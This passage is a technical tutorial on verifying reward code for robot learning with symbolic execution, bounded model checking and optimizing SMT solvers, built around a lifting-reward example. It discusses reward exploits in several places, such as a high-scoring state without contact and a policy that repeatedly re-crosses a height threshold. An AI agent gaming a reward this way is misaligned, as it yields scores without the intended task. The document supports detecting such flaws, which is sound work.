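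Merging also loses the separate rows of the path table. Once the two contact cases are merged into one state, the solver returns only the maximum over both, which is 26.

A function summary avoids exploring the same code again at every call. The executor analyses a function once and stores, for each path, a precondition that defines when the path applies and a postcondition that gives its effect. For the lifting reward, the summary consists of the six feasible rows of the path table. The total reward over ten steps still has all its combinations of paths, but the executor does not have to run the code for each one.

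A much cruder summary is sometimes enough. If the summary is that one call never returns more than 26, then ten calls never return more than 260 in total, and the executor doesn't have to explore any combinations of paths to prove it. This bound is loose when the steps depend on each other. For example, if the object starts on the table and rises by at most 0.2 m per step, the highest possible total is 215, not 260. Choosing a summary that is small and precise enough takes judgement, and *Divide, Conquer and Verify* (2023) notes that very specialized summaries are hard to produce automatically.

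Concolic execution, the method DART uses, can also start from a chosen input, called a seed, instead of a random one. As Baldoni and colleagues explain, the executor needs no feasibility queries while it follows the seed's path, because the run itself shows that the path is feasible. Microsoft's tool SAGE then negates each condition on the path in turn, so one run produces many new inputs.

Suppose the seed is the intended state for the lifting reward, with d = 0, h = 0.3 and contact. Negating its three conditions one at a time leads to paths with maxima of 6, 1 and 26. The 25-point path differs from the seed in two decisions, so the executor finds it only in the second round. Good seeds are easy to get for reward code because any simulator run supplies thousands of states. The robot has also been in those states, so a high-scoring state a few decisions away is more likely to be physically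 possible than one the solver constructs from scratch.

The conditions that concolic execution records may be incomplete. If the reward calls compiled code that the executor can't follow, a new input may take a different path from the one predicted. Baldoni and colleagues cite a divergence rate of more than 60 percent in the work on SAGE. They also point out that the executor may miss paths altogether, so it can't prove a bound.

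All these methods postpone path explosion. Bailey and Nicholas say the same of pruning with heuristics, which makes larger programs feasible but doesn't solve the problem. Finding a maximum is made easier mostly by the fact that most paths only have to be proved worse than the best one, which is often much easier than exploring them.

### Dropping paths that can't win

Branch and bound is a general method for searching a tree of possibilities for its best solution. *Disjunctive Delimited Control* (2020) explains that the search can skip a branch if a bound on everything in it doesn't improve on a solution already found. A symbolic executor already has the tree, so it only needs to store the best reward so far and add "reward above this" to every path condition. If the solver then returns unsat, the path is either impossible or can't beat the best reward, and the executor drops it.

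This works directly for finished paths, whose score is a complete expression, but later lines can still raise the score of an unfinished path. *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* (2017) states formally that a search may discard a branch only if nothing in it can beat the best value so far. In the paper's example, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, the upper bound on a branch is the size of the current group plus the number of points that could still join.

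For a reward program, the corresponding bound is the score so far plus the most that the remaining lines can add. In the lifting reward, the two height tests can together add at most 20 + 5 = 25 points, and the last test can add at most 5. So after `if c` the condition to check is r + 25 > best, and after `if h > 0.1` it is r + 5 > best.

Suppose the executor searches depth-first and always takes the successful side of a test first. It finishes the path with contact and h above 0.3, finds the maximum 26, and returns to the states it left behind:

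| State | Score so far | Most that can follow | Can it exceed 26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.1 < h ≤ 0.3 | −d + 1 + 20h | 0 | unsat, at most 7 |
| Contact, h ≤ 0.1 | −d + 1 | 5 | unsat, at most 6 |
| No contact | −d | 25 | unsat, at most 25 |

Three queries finish the search and prove that 26 is the maximum for the whole program. The last query removes half of the tree. The search had to compute the maximum of only one path.

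If the executor takes the failing side first, it has to compute four maxima, and its best value rises from 0 to 6, then 25, then 26. Choosing the waiting state with the highest bound avoids this without relying on a lucky order. After `if c`, the bounds are 26 with contact and 25 without, so the executor continues with contact. It can stop once a finished path's maximum is at least as high as the bound of every waiting state.

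A good starting value helps too. For instance, if a simulator run has already produced a score of 20, four of the six paths in the lifting reward can be ruled out before the search begins.

The bound on the remaining lines must never be too low. If someone forgets the last test and uses 20 instead of 25, the search can drop the best path and report a false maximum. A bound that is too high only causes unnecessary work. Such loose bounds are common when tests exclude each other. If a reward gives 10 points for a closed gripper and 10 for an open one, no state can get both, but simple addition gives a bound of 20. The executor then continues along paths that a tighter bound would have ruled out, and in the worst case it still visits every path.

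Strict pruning can also remove the most important result. In the search above, the executor dropped the states without contact because they score at most 25, but those states include the lifting reward's worst flaw. One remedy is to run the search with c required to be false. Another is to keep every path that scores within a margin of the best, such as 2 points. The condition for the states without contact is then −d + 25 > 24, which is sat, so the search returns both the 26-point path and the 25-point path.

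### Learning the bound from finished paths

The bound on the remaining lines can be computed automatically. *TracerX* (Jaffar, Maghareh and colleagues, 2020) extends KLEE to derive such conditions from the paths it has finished. After each path, the tool works backwards through the code and computes the condition, called an interpolant, that must have held at each earlier point for the final check to succeed. When another path reaches the same point and satisfies the stored interpolant, the executor can stop exploring that path.

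When the executor checks r ≤ 26 on the lifting reward, it may explore the three paths with contact first. The lines after the contact test add at most 25, so every continuation passes the check if r ≤ 1 just before the height tests. The tool stores this condition. The state without contact reaches the same point with r = −d, which is never above 0, so the executor can skip its three paths.

The saving grows quickly with the number of tests. If 20 independent tests each add some points and the executor takes the successful side first, it needs one complete path and 20 short checks instead of 1,048,576 paths. The stored conditions are less useful when the tests share inputs, because each condition must then include those inputs as well as r, and fewer states satisfy it.

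Jaffar and colleagues introduce their method with the problem of finding the shortest route through a network. The program adds up the distances along a route and checks that the total is at least a given number. Running it with different numbers finds the shortest route. In a network with four nodes, their proof that every route is at least 90 long had a margin of 5, so it also proved a lower bound of 95, the exact length of the shortest route.

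The same approach works for a reward. A proof that the lifting reward never exceeds 30 would leave a margin of 4, so it would also prove that the reward never exceeds 26. On larger networks of this kind, TracerX handled 1,000 nodes, while CBMC handled 100 and ordinary KLEE handled 25. This is a single example chosen to suit the method, and Jaffar and colleagues say that computing interpolants may take more work than it saves on some programs.

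### The same problem with running time

Finding the state with the highest reward is similar to worst-case analysis, a well-studied problem in software testing. Worst-case analysis looks for the input that makes a program run longest or use the most of some other resource, such as memory. Resource use accumulates along a path, just as reward does, so the search methods used in worst-case analysis are worth borrowing.

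Some tools use small inputs to guide the search on larger ones. WISE, from 2009, explores a program exhaustively at small sizes, looks for branches that always go the same way in the worst case, and fixes those decisions at larger sizes. This would work perfectly over ten independent steps of the lifting reward. The best total always comes from passing every test, so a tool that has explored one or two steps can pick the right path out of 60 million without searching the others.

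WISE works less well when the steps depend on each other. If the object starts on the table and rises by at most 0.2 m per step, the best run fails the test `h > 0.3` at the first step and passes it at every later step. WISE therefore cannot fix one outcome for that test and must try both branches each time.

SPF-WCA, from 2017, lets a decision depend on the ones before it, but someone has to choose how many to include. A history of two would be too short here, because the two decisions before that test (contact, and h above 0.1) are the same at every step.

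*PYSE* reports that, without such patterns, SPF-WCA predicted the wrong worst case for a route-planning program with 20 inputs after running for 144 minutes. The paper's own tool, PySE, learns at the full input size. A neural network chooses a direction at each branch and receives 1 point for a feasible choice and −20 for an impossible one, so reinforcement learning gradually leads it to the longest path. On the route-planning program, PySE needed 1,020 paths, compared with 91,275 for WISE. PySE still took longer, at 173 minutes compared with 114, but WISE's time excludes the learning it did on small inputs.

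Learning from small inputs also fails if some code runs only at larger sizes. For example, if a reward adds a bonus once the object has stayed up for 50 steps, exploring five or ten steps would not reveal the bonus.

Language models can also do the extrapolation. Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, gave models the worst-case path conditions of a program at several small sizes and asked for the condition at a larger one. They used Z3 to check whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one. GPT-4.1 was right on 44 percent of 671 tasks. A model with only 3 billion parameters rose from 10 to 41 percent after training with Z3's result as its reward. A wrong guess does little harm in a search for high scores, because one can solve the proposed condition for an input and run the program on it. This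 doesn't prove that no other path is worse, even when the guess is correct.

### Badger: a fuzzer and a symbolic executor together

A fuzzer makes small random changes to inputs, runs the program on the results, and keeps the inputs that do something new. It is fast, but rarely gets past conditions that few inputs satisfy. *Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) runs a fuzzer and a symbolic executor in parallel on Java programs. Its fuzzer keeps an input if it reaches new code or uses more resources than any earlier input.

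The symbolic executor regularly imports these inputs and arranges their paths in a tree. Each leaf's score is the cost of its path, and each inner node's score is the average of its children's scores. The executor then picks a node with an unexplored branch, preferring nodes that could lead to new code and, after those, nodes with high scores. From there it explores a few branches further, solves the new path conditions, and runs the program on the resulting inputs. It sends inputs that reach new code or exceed the highest cost so far back to the fuzzer.

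Badger also handles costs that depend on the input, which makes it the closest of these tools to a reward search. The user marks a variable as the cost, and the executor tracks it as a symbolic expression. In one example, a function adds up the absolute values of its inputs. When it has two inputs, s₁ and s₂, the path with condition s₁ > 0 and s₂ > 0 has cost s₁ + s₂. If the inputs range from −100 to 100, Z3's optimizer maximizes this cost by setting both to 100. Replacing the sum with r would turn this into a search for high reward.

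Noller and colleagues let each method run for five hours and averaged the highest costs over 5 or 10 runs:

| Program | Badger | Fuzzer alone | Symbolic executor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort, 64 numbers | 9,850 | 9,533 | 3,025 |
| Quicksort, 64 numbers | 3,683 | 3,719 | 2,970 |
| Smart contract, 50 items | 16,218,905 | 11,934,664 | 1,000,107 |

The sorting programs are measured by the number of jumps they execute, and the smart contract by gas, the fee that the Ethereum network charges for computation, which depends on the input values. Badger had a clear advantage on the smart contract. On insertion sort, its advantage was mainly speed, as it reached the fuzzer's final result in 61 minutes, while the fuzzer took 219. The fuzzer alone did slightly better on quicksort and on a hash table, which Noller and colleagues attribute to chance. Badger also ran two processes, while each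 of its parts ran only one when tested alone, so some of its lead may come from the extra computing power.

### PathFuzzing: evolving the decisions

*PathFuzzing* (Chen and Wang, 2025) applies random changes to paths. It writes a path as a string of bits, one per branch, with 1 for a test that succeeds. For the lifting reward, path 111 has a maximum of 26 and path 011 has a maximum of 25. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of strings, flips bits and exchanges pieces between strings. It gives priority to strings with high costs, and also to strings that differ from the rest, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one type of path. At the end, the solver turns the best path into a concrete input.

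Many random strings would describe impossible paths. PathFuzzing avoids this by using up a bit only when both directions are feasible. In the lifting reward, a string that starts with 00 implies h ≤ 0.1. This rules out h > 0.3, the last test, so the executor ignores the third bit. With this rule, every string leads to a feasible path. The rule normally requires a solver call at each symbolic branch, and these calls can take most of the running time. Chen and Wang avoid some of them by marking branches where both directions are always possible, which they did by hand in their experiments.

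PathFuzzing was tested on 19 programs, with at least four runs of up to two hours each. It found higher costs than a fuzzer on 13 programs, than a symbolic executor on 17, and than both on 12. It did best on small programs with large inputs, where a path has many decisions but each takes little computation to evaluate.

These results call for some caution because Chen and Wang wrote their own versions of the competing methods, used no program much longer than about 100 lines, and sometimes adjusted the number of strings to suit the program. For rewards, the more serious limitation is that only one of the 19 programs, a version of Badger's smart contract, has a cost that depends on the input values. All three methods found the same maximum on that program, so the experiment gives almost no evidence about costs of this type.

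### What carries over to rewards

The same division of labour works well here, with a random or evolutionary search picking the branch decisions and a solver finding the best state for each set of decisions. Chen and Wang define the cost of a path as the highest cost of any input that takes it, which is what the right-hand column of the path table gives for the lifting reward. Bit strings suit rewards over many steps especially well, since ten steps of the lifting reward need at most 30 bits.

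The guidance needs more changes. Running time only increases along a path, so a long path is usually a slow one. But every path through the lifting reward has three tests, so searching for the longest path would not help. Rewards also contain penalties, so a path with a low reward halfway may end with a high one. Even small details can depend on the assumption that the quantity being maximized is positive. The basic version of PathFuzzing gives impossible paths a score of −1, which would rank them above a feasible path whose best score is −2.

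The reward from one run is also a poor estimate of the highest reward on its path. Every input on a path executes the same number of jumps, but the reward can vary between inputs. In the lifting reward, the path without contact and with h above 0.3 gives 9.2 at d = 2 and h = 0.31, but 25 at d = 0 and h = 1. Each promising path therefore needs its own maximization, which is practical for linear scores but may be slow for rewards with products or exponentials.

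Badger's averages would also need to change. Averaging the three maxima without contact (0, 6 and 25) upwards through the tree gives 7.75, which hides the 25. It is better to give each node the score of its best child.

None of these worst-case tools proves that its result is the maximum when it has explored only part of the tree. They are most useful for supplying a high starting value to a branch-and-bound search, which can then find a better path or prove that the remaining paths score no higher. If the search runs out of time, the best witness so far is still a real input that achieves the reported score.

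## Covering all paths at once with bounded model checking

Bounded model checking (BMC) limits each loop to a fixed number of iterations and translates the whole reward program into a single formula. One solver call then covers every path up to that limit, but the solver has to handle all the branches itself.

### The lifting reward as one formula

The lifting reward has no loops, so the translation starts with its assignments. A line like `r = r + 1` is fine as a command, but as an equation it has no solution. The tool therefore gives r a new name each time the program assigns to it, which compiler writers call static single assignment form. Each `if` becomes an if-then-else term that picks the new value or keeps the old one. To check the claim that the reward never exceeds 10, the tool adds the opposite of the claim as the last line:

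```text
0 <= d <= 2,  0 <= h <= 1
r0 = -d
r1 = If(c,       r0 + 1,    r0)
r2 = If(h > 0.1, r1 + 20*h, r1)
r3 = If(h > 0.3, r2 + 5,    r2)
r3 > 10
```

Any solution is a state that scores above 10. For example, with d = 0, h = 0.5 and c true, the four values of r are 0, 1, 11 and 16. If we replace the 10 with 26, the solver returns unsat, so this single query proves that no state scores above 26 on any of the six paths.

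The new names also keep the formula small, because each test adds one line. If we substituted each expression into the next line instead, r3 would contain r2 twice, r2 would contain r1 twice, and r0 would appear eight times. With twenty tests, r0 would appear about a million times.

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this formula. Kani is a model checker for Rust that uses the C model checker CBMC as its engine. Each assignment becomes a guarded equation, g → x = e, where g is the condition under which the program reaches that line. The formula joins these equations with "and", then adds the negated assertions, joined with "or", so any solution must violate at least one assertion.

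### Small formulas can still be hard

The difference in size is largest when the program runs over several time steps. If the steps are independent, ten calls of the lifting reward give 30 if-then-else terms:

| Steps | If-then-else terms | Feasible paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 30 | 60,466,176 |
| 20 | 60 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The solver still has to determine which way each test goes, but it can often rule out many combinations at once. Once it finds that h ≤ 0.1 and h > 0.3 contradict each other at step 7, it stores that conflict and never tries the pair again, whatever happens at the other nine steps. A plain path-by-path executor has to derive the contradiction again on every path that reaches step 7. However, the solver isn't guaranteed to find enough of these conflicts, and in the worst case its work grows exponentially too.

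Delmas and colleagues ran into this with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Its loop replaces two numbers with the smaller one and a remainder until the remainder is zero. For 64-bit inputs the loop runs at most 93 times, so the formula needs only 94 copies of a three-line body, but the solver didn't finish within an hour. The program has little branching, so the likely cause is the arithmetic, a long chain of 64-bit remainders, each depending on the one before.

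They then replaced the loop with an invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. With the invariant, Z3 needed 0.54 seconds, but this faster run proved only that the result is positive, while the original query checked whether the result divides both inputs. Z3 couldn't derive that stronger property from the invariant automatically.

### Loops that run longer than the limit

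Take again a reward that adds 1 point per contact point, and suppose that the simulator allows up to eight:

```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    r = r + 1
    i = i + 1
```

If r starts at 0, the highest score is 8. A tool that unrolls three rounds turns the loop into three nested `if` statements, and it then has to do something about states in which `i < n` is still true after the third. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, describe three options, which give these results when we ask CBMC to prove r ≤ 3:

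| After the last round | Result | What happens to states with n above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the loop has ended | bound holds | CBMC silently leaves them out |
| Assert that the loop has ended | failure, with a trace such as n = 4 | CBMC reports that the limit is too low |
| Continue after the loop anyway | bound holds | CBMC gives them 3 points, although the real program gives more |

The check in the middle row is an unwinding assertion. If it passes, no input within the stated ranges can run the loop past the limit, so a proved bound holds for all of those inputs. Without it, "r ≤ 3" means only that no state scores above 3 within three rounds.

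The `--partial-loops` option in the bottom row can also produce falsely high scores. If the loop subtracts 1 point per collision, a state with eight collisions may score −3 instead of −8. Diffblue's *CProver manual* warns that paths found this way may not exist in the original program.

CBMC used to leave unwinding assertions off unless the user requested them, so old tutorials can be misleading. According to Debian's *CBMC(1)*, the tool's manual page, they have been on by default since version 6.0, but they can't be combined with `--cover`, the option that generates test inputs. The unwinding limit applies to the number of times the program checks the loop condition. A loop over eight contact points therefore needs a limit of 9, because the ninth check ends the loop.

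Other tools report an insufficient limit differently. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), CPAchecker returns TRUE only if the limit covers all iterations of every loop. If the limit falls short and CPAchecker has found no violation, it returns UNKNOWN.

One can always make an unwinding assertion pass by restricting the input. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) notes that proof harnesses do this in practice, and that the proof then holds only for the restricted range. For example, limiting n to 3 would make both the unwinding assertion and the bound r ≤ 3 pass.

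### Rewards summed over several steps

To find the highest total reward over an episode, the formula needs one copy of the reward per step and a transition rule that connects the steps. The simplest rule for the lifting reward is the one from the path counts, where the object starts on the table and its height changes by at most 0.2 m per step. For a C port of the reward, the CBMC harness looks like this:

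```c
double nondet_double(void);
_Bool nondet_bool(void);

int main(void) {
    double h = 0, total = 0;
    for (int t = 0; t < 10; t++) {
        double d = nondet_double();
        double change = nondet_double();
        _Bool c = nondet_bool();
        __CPROVER_assume(0 <= d && d <= 2);
        __CPROVER_assume(-0.2 <= change && change <= 0.2);
        h = h + change;
        __CPROVER_assume(0 <= h && h <= 1);
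        total = total + lifting_reward(d, h, c);
    }
    __CPROVER_assert(total <= 216, "total reward");
}
```

The `nondet` functions return arbitrary values, and each `__CPROVER_assume` removes the values outside a range. The assertion's bound is one point above the true maximum of 215 to leave room for rounding. If we lower the bound to 200, the assertion fails, and the counterexample is a ten-step run with the values of d, h and c at every step. A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, would only multiply each step's score by a constant.

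A query over several steps can find exploits that a single-state query misses. Suppose the author replaces both height terms with a single 5-point bonus each time the object rises past 0.3 m. No single step can then score above 6. A gripper that touches the object throughout, raises it once and holds it there gets 15 points over ten steps. Asking the solver for a total above 15 returns sat, and the best run scores 35. In that run, the gripper earns the bonus five times by lowering the object back to 0.3 m after each crossing and raising it again, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored by collecting the same rewards repeatedly.

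The proof guarantees the bound of 215 only if the transition rule allows every movement that the simulator allows. If the arm can throw the object half a metre upwards in one step, the true maximum is 250, and the proof doesn't cover that run. As with input ranges, allowing too much does less harm. The rule above lets the object hover at 1 m without contact and lets the gripper jump two metres between steps, which can only add impossible counterexamples. Recorded simulator runs are an easy way to check the rule. A single recorded step with a larger change in height than the rule allows shows that the rule is wrong, though finding no such step doesn't show that it is right.

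The number of steps also matters, because some behaviour only appears after a quantity has built up. Kroening and colleagues use a drone autopilot whose loop reads a desired and a measured climb speed each round and adds up the error. They asked CBMC for inputs that exercise all the conditions in the code within six rounds. Two of the five resulting tests needed all six rounds.

### How CBMC and ESBMC do it

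CBMC first rewrites all branches and loops as conditional jumps. It then executes this program symbolically, unrolling the loops, and produces the list of guarded equations. It translates every number and operation in these equations into individual bits, so the result follows the machine's arithmetic exactly. A SAT solver looks for a solution, and CBMC turns any solution back into a trace of assignments that reads like a debugger log. The option `--show-vcc` prints the equations, which is useful for checking how CBMC has encoded a reward.

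CBMC can report success without having checked anything. Kroening and colleagues run it on a short absolute-value function that contains no assertions, and it prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" after generating zero conditions to check. With the overflow check switched on, the same function produces a formula of 221 variables and 203 clauses. The solver takes about 4 milliseconds to find the one input that fails, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit into a signed 32-bit integer.

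Assumptions can cause the same problem. If two of them contradict each other, no state satisfies both, so every assertion after them passes. An assumption affects only the assertions after it, so the ranges in a reward harness belong above the call.

*SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) introduced the design behind ESBMC. The design kept CBMC's front end unchanged and added a back end that can represent variables as bit-vectors or as mathematical integers and reals. CBMC can now also call Z3 and several other SMT solvers.

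ESBMC can also raise the loop limit automatically. It checks one round, then two, and so on, until it finds a violation or a proof or runs out of resources. The solver reuses results from the shorter version, which according to Dantas and colleagues made verification more than three times as fast for programs that need deep unrolling. They also report that memory use can become prohibitive beyond about 500 rounds. This limits its use on rewards, because many robot-learning episodes are longer.

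To prove a claim for any number of rounds, ESBMC uses k-induction. It checks the first k rounds directly. It then assumes that the claim holds for k rounds in a row, starting from any state, and tries to prove it for the next round. For the lifting reward, k = 1 is enough to prove that the total after t steps is at most 26t in episodes of every length, because no step can add more than 26.

More precise claims are harder to prove. "The total never exceeds 215 in ten steps" is true, but the induction fails for small k. Its assumption allows a total of 215 after nine steps, and the tenth could then add 26. The total after nine steps is actually at most 189, but the assumption doesn't include that bound. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes the same difficulty in industrial controllers, which also repeat one loop indefinitely. The method proves properties that don't depend on values carried over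 from earlier rounds, but it may return "unknown" for those that do.

The remedy is to supply additional facts. Here it is enough to add that the height after t steps is at most 0.2t and that the total is at most 5 after one step, 19 after two, 37 after three, and so on. ESBMC can compute ranges for individual variables automatically, and Dantas and colleagues report that this increased the number of programs it could prove correct by up to 7 percent. But separate ranges for the total and the step number don't show how the two are related. A person or a language model has to propose facts that relate them, and ESBMC can check those facts before using them.

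### Finding the maximum with repeated calls

A model checker only confirms or refutes a bound. To find the maximum, we can call it repeatedly, using the score of each witness as the next bound. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* (Araújo, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm for this that works with ESBMC. The algorithm minimizes functions, but we can use it to search for high reward by negating the reward.

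Their algorithm first restricts the inputs to whole numbers. On the lifting reward, we could start from the intended state, which scores 7. Querying the solver for a score above 7 might return d = 2, h = 1 and c false, which scores 23. A query for more than 23 might return the 25-point state, and the next query the 26-point state. A query for more than 26 is then unsat. The algorithm then allows one decimal place, then two, and checks each time whether any state scores above 26.

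Without such a grid the search might never end, since over the real numbers each witness could be slightly better than the last. A grid has only finitely many inputs, and Araújo and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best of them. The proof doesn't cover inputs between grid points. If a reward has a large bonus for heights between 0.3331 and 0.3339, a search with three decimal places will miss it and still report that it has found the maximum. The final unsat therefore rules out better inputs only on the grid, not over the full ranges.

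They tested the algorithm on 30 standard functions of two variables, and it found the known minimum of every one with each of three solvers. The times varied enormously. These are averages over 20 runs, in seconds:

| Function | Boolector | Z3 | MathSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Booth | 2,660 | 972 | 5 |
| Cube | 170,779 | 77,684 | 5 |
| Cosine | 393 | 2,358 | 3,678 |
| Schaffer 4 | 6,785 | 14,738 | 33,897 |

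The longest time, for Cube with Boolector, is about 47 hours. Comparing the solvers on Cube isn't quite fair, because Boolector and Z3 used double-precision numbers and MathSAT used single-precision ones. MathSAT was the fastest on 18 of the 30 functions but by far the slowest on some others, so when a reward takes too long, the obvious first step is to try a second solver.

One of two faster variants requires a known limit on the result, such as zero for a sum of squares, and stops as soon as a witness reaches it. This reduced the time for Cube to 2 seconds or less with every solver. For a reward program, the sum of everything it can add may serve as this limit. In the lifting reward that sum is 26, so the search ends at the first witness with 26 points. If the sum is higher than the true maximum, no witness can reach it, and the solver still has to prove the maximum.

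The other variant searches only near the best point from the previous, coarser grid. It was about 1,000 times faster with Boolector, but it is valid only for convex functions, which have a single valley. A reward with thresholds usually has several peaks, so this variant could return one that isn't the highest.

Araújo and colleagues also compared their best variant for each function with five conventional optimizers, including a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing. These usually took 10 seconds or less, but they often stopped at a local minimum. On the Alpine 1 function, none of them succeeded in more than half of its runs, while the solver-based search took 2 seconds. All five scored 0 percent on Step 2, which is hard to believe if reaching the lowest value counted as a success, because the function is a staircase with a wide, flat lowest stair. The test functions also had only two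 variables, which is few for a reward program, so the times are a poor guide to how long a program with a dozen inputs would take.

Optimizing solvers perform a similar search internally, without a new model-checking run for each bound.

### One formula or separate paths

CBMC normally checks all paths at once, but its `--paths` option checks them one at a time. When the `--paths` mode entered the annual software verification competition in 2019, the ordinary mode did better on most programs. Many of these programs were small, and solving everything at once took less time than saving and resuming paths. CBMC also did better than ordinary KLEE on Jaffar and colleagues' shortest-route example, but not better than their own path-based tool.

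Based on these results, a single formula is the better choice for rewards with many shallow branches and simple arithmetic, for rewards summed over steps, and for proofs, which have to cover all the paths anyway. Solving each path separately uses less memory, can be done in parallel and often finds a first high-scoring state much sooner.

Exploring paths separately also works better when there are few branches and the arithmetic is hard. ManiSkill's peg reward has two `if` statements and two uses of tanh, a function that solvers handle badly. If `success` is true, the reward is exactly 3 and neither tanh matters. If the gripper is grasping the peg, only one does. Exploring the paths separately settles the first case immediately and leaves a simpler formula for the second, whereas a single formula for all paths includes both uses of tanh.

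The two approaches also combine well. Running BMC on the lifting reward twice, once with c true and once with c false, halves the case analysis in each call and gives separate maxima of 26 and 25. For most rewards, the best tests to split on are those in the intent predicate, because the answers then distinguish successes from failures.

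## Computing the maximum with an optimizing solver

An optimizing solver takes the same formula as a bound query, but with a term to maximize in place of the bound. It returns the highest value of that term and a state that produces it. *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories* (Masina and Sebastiani, 2025) defines this problem, optimization modulo theories (OMT), as finding a solution to a formula that minimizes an objective. To maximize a reward r, the solver minimizes −r.

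In the Z3 version of the lifting reward, only the lines after the definition of r change:

```python
opt = Optimize()
opt.add(0 <= d, d <= 2, 0 <= h, h <= 1)
best = opt.maximize(r)
print(opt.check(), best.value())    # sat 26
```

Adding `Not(c)` to the constraints changes the answer to 25. The same method works for rewards over several steps. The CBMC harness for ten steps needed a bound to test, whereas an optimizer takes the total reward as the objective (the term to maximize) and returns its maximum, 215.

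The `maximize` command belongs to νZ, the optimizing part of Z3. *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015) describes its methods for linear objectives and for soft constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty. Much of the research uses a second tool, OptiMathSAT, which extends the SMT solver MathSAT5.

### Climbing from case to case

The usual method is linear search, so named because the bound moves up one improvement at a time, not because of linear arithmetic. It relies on the two layers of an SMT solver. When the SAT layer has chosen a truth value for every test in the program, a single case remains. In the lifting reward, a case is one row of the path table, and its score is a linear expression such as −d + 20h + 5.

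Each round has three steps:

1. Find any state that scores above the best value so far.
2. Keep that state's case fixed and compute the highest score within it.
3. Make this score the new best value and start again.

The search ends when step 1 returns unsat.

Step 2 uses the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear optimization. The inequalities of a case enclose a region with flat sides, and if a linear score has a maximum on such a region, it reaches that maximum at a corner. Simplex starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to neighbouring corners as long as the score rises. In the case without contact and with h above 0.3, the region is a rectangle. From the corner d = 2, h = 0.3, where the score is 9, simplex might first raise h to 1, which increases the score to 23, and then lower d to 0, which increases it to 25. Both neighbouring corners score less, so 25 is the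 maximum for this case.

Suppose the first state that the solver finds is a very poor one, with the object on the table and the gripper two metres away. The whole search could then go like this:

| Requirement | State found | Its score | Highest score in its case |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | d = 2, h = 0, no contact | −2 | 0 |
| r > 0 | d = 0.5, h = 0, contact | 0.5 | 1 |
| r > 1 | d = 1, h = 0.2, no contact | 3 | 6 |
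| r > 6 | d = 2, h = 0.5, no contact | 13 | 25 |
| r > 25 | d = 0.5, h = 1, contact | 25.5 | 26 |
| r > 26 | unsat | | |

The solver finds the maximum and proves that no state exceeds it in six queries. The search skips the case with contact and a height between 0.1 and 0.3, because that case yields at most 7 points and the required reward had already risen to 25. Two queries would be enough if the first state already reached the maximum. In the worst case, the solver goes through all six cases in ascending order of reward, which takes seven queries.

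The simplex step guarantees that the search ends. Once the solver has maximized a case, no state in that case can meet the next requirement, so the solver never returns to that case. A program without unlimited loops has only finitely many cases. Without simplex, the scores could keep rising towards 26 forever, which is why Araújo and colleagues needed their grid.

The solver also keeps learned conflicts from one round to the next. A user can stop it at any time and use the best state found so far, which Masina and Sebastiani consider especially valuable in industry, where the true optimum is often infeasible to find. In the table, stopping after the fourth row would give the 25-point state that nothing touches.

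### Binary search

Linear search can pass through many low-reward cases before it reaches the maximum. Binary search is meant to skip them by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the maximum and testing the value halfway between the two.

Suppose the lower limit for the lifting reward is 7, the score of the intended state, and a safe but loose upper limit is 40. The first query is r > 23.5, which rules out the four lowest-scoring cases at once. The solver might return d = 2, h = 1 with contact, which scores 24, and simplex then raises the score to 26.

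At this point the search has found the maximum but hasn't proved that it is the maximum. It tests 33, then 29.5, 27.75 and 26.875. Each test returns unsat and halves the distance between the two limits, but over the real numbers this distance never reaches zero, so the search would go on forever. Masina and Sebastiani point out that a solver therefore has to mix linear steps into a binary search over the reals. Here a single linear step, r > 26, returns unsat, which proves that 26 is the maximum and ends the search. The problem doesn't arise with whole numbers or machine numbers, because only finitely many values lie between the limits.

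### Dropping conditions that don't matter

A case usually fixes every test in the formula, including some whose outcome makes no difference. Masina and Sebastiani noticed that these extra conditions can keep the simplex step from reaching a higher value.

For example, a reward might be 20h, plus 5 points if `c or h <= 0.5`, where c means contact. The solver finds a state with contact and h = 0.4, so both sides of the `or` are true. If simplex must satisfy both, it stops at h = 0.5 with 15 points. But contact alone earns the bonus, so the condition h ≤ 0.5 can be dropped, and simplex then reaches h = 1 and 25 points in the same round. In Masina and Sebastiani's example, dropping two unnecessary conditions improves the first result from 6 to 12, which is the overall optimum.

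They added two versions of this idea to OptiMathSAT. The basic version goes through the conditions one by one and drops each one that isn't needed to satisfy the formula. The guided version runs simplex, identifies the conditions that form the corner where simplex stopped, and tries to drop those. It then repeats the process.

They tested both on 1,520 scheduling problems from automated planning, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Ordinary linear search ran out of time on 246 of them, the basic version on 211 and the guided version on 212. Both versions were up to twice as fast as linear search. They also tested 100 packing problems, in which the solver arranges 25 to 100 rectangles in a strip to use as little length as possible. None of the three methods finished any of these in 20 minutes, but only the guided version found much better arrangements than linear search in that time.

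The packing result also suggests that size can make a problem hard even when its arithmetic is entirely linear. Just 25 rectangles form 300 pairs that must not overlap, and each pair adds a choice. A reward summed over many steps can have just as many choices. The reductions can help only if the program has conditions to drop. The lifting reward has none, because each of its tests decides whether a line adds points.

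### Several objectives at once

*Symbolic Optimization with SMT Solvers* (Li, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2014) presents Symba, a tool that finds exact maxima by sending ordinary queries to Z3, without access to the solver's internals. It doesn't use simplex, and instead moves from boundary to boundary. A boundary is where one of the formula's inequalities holds with equality, for example where an input is at the end of its range.

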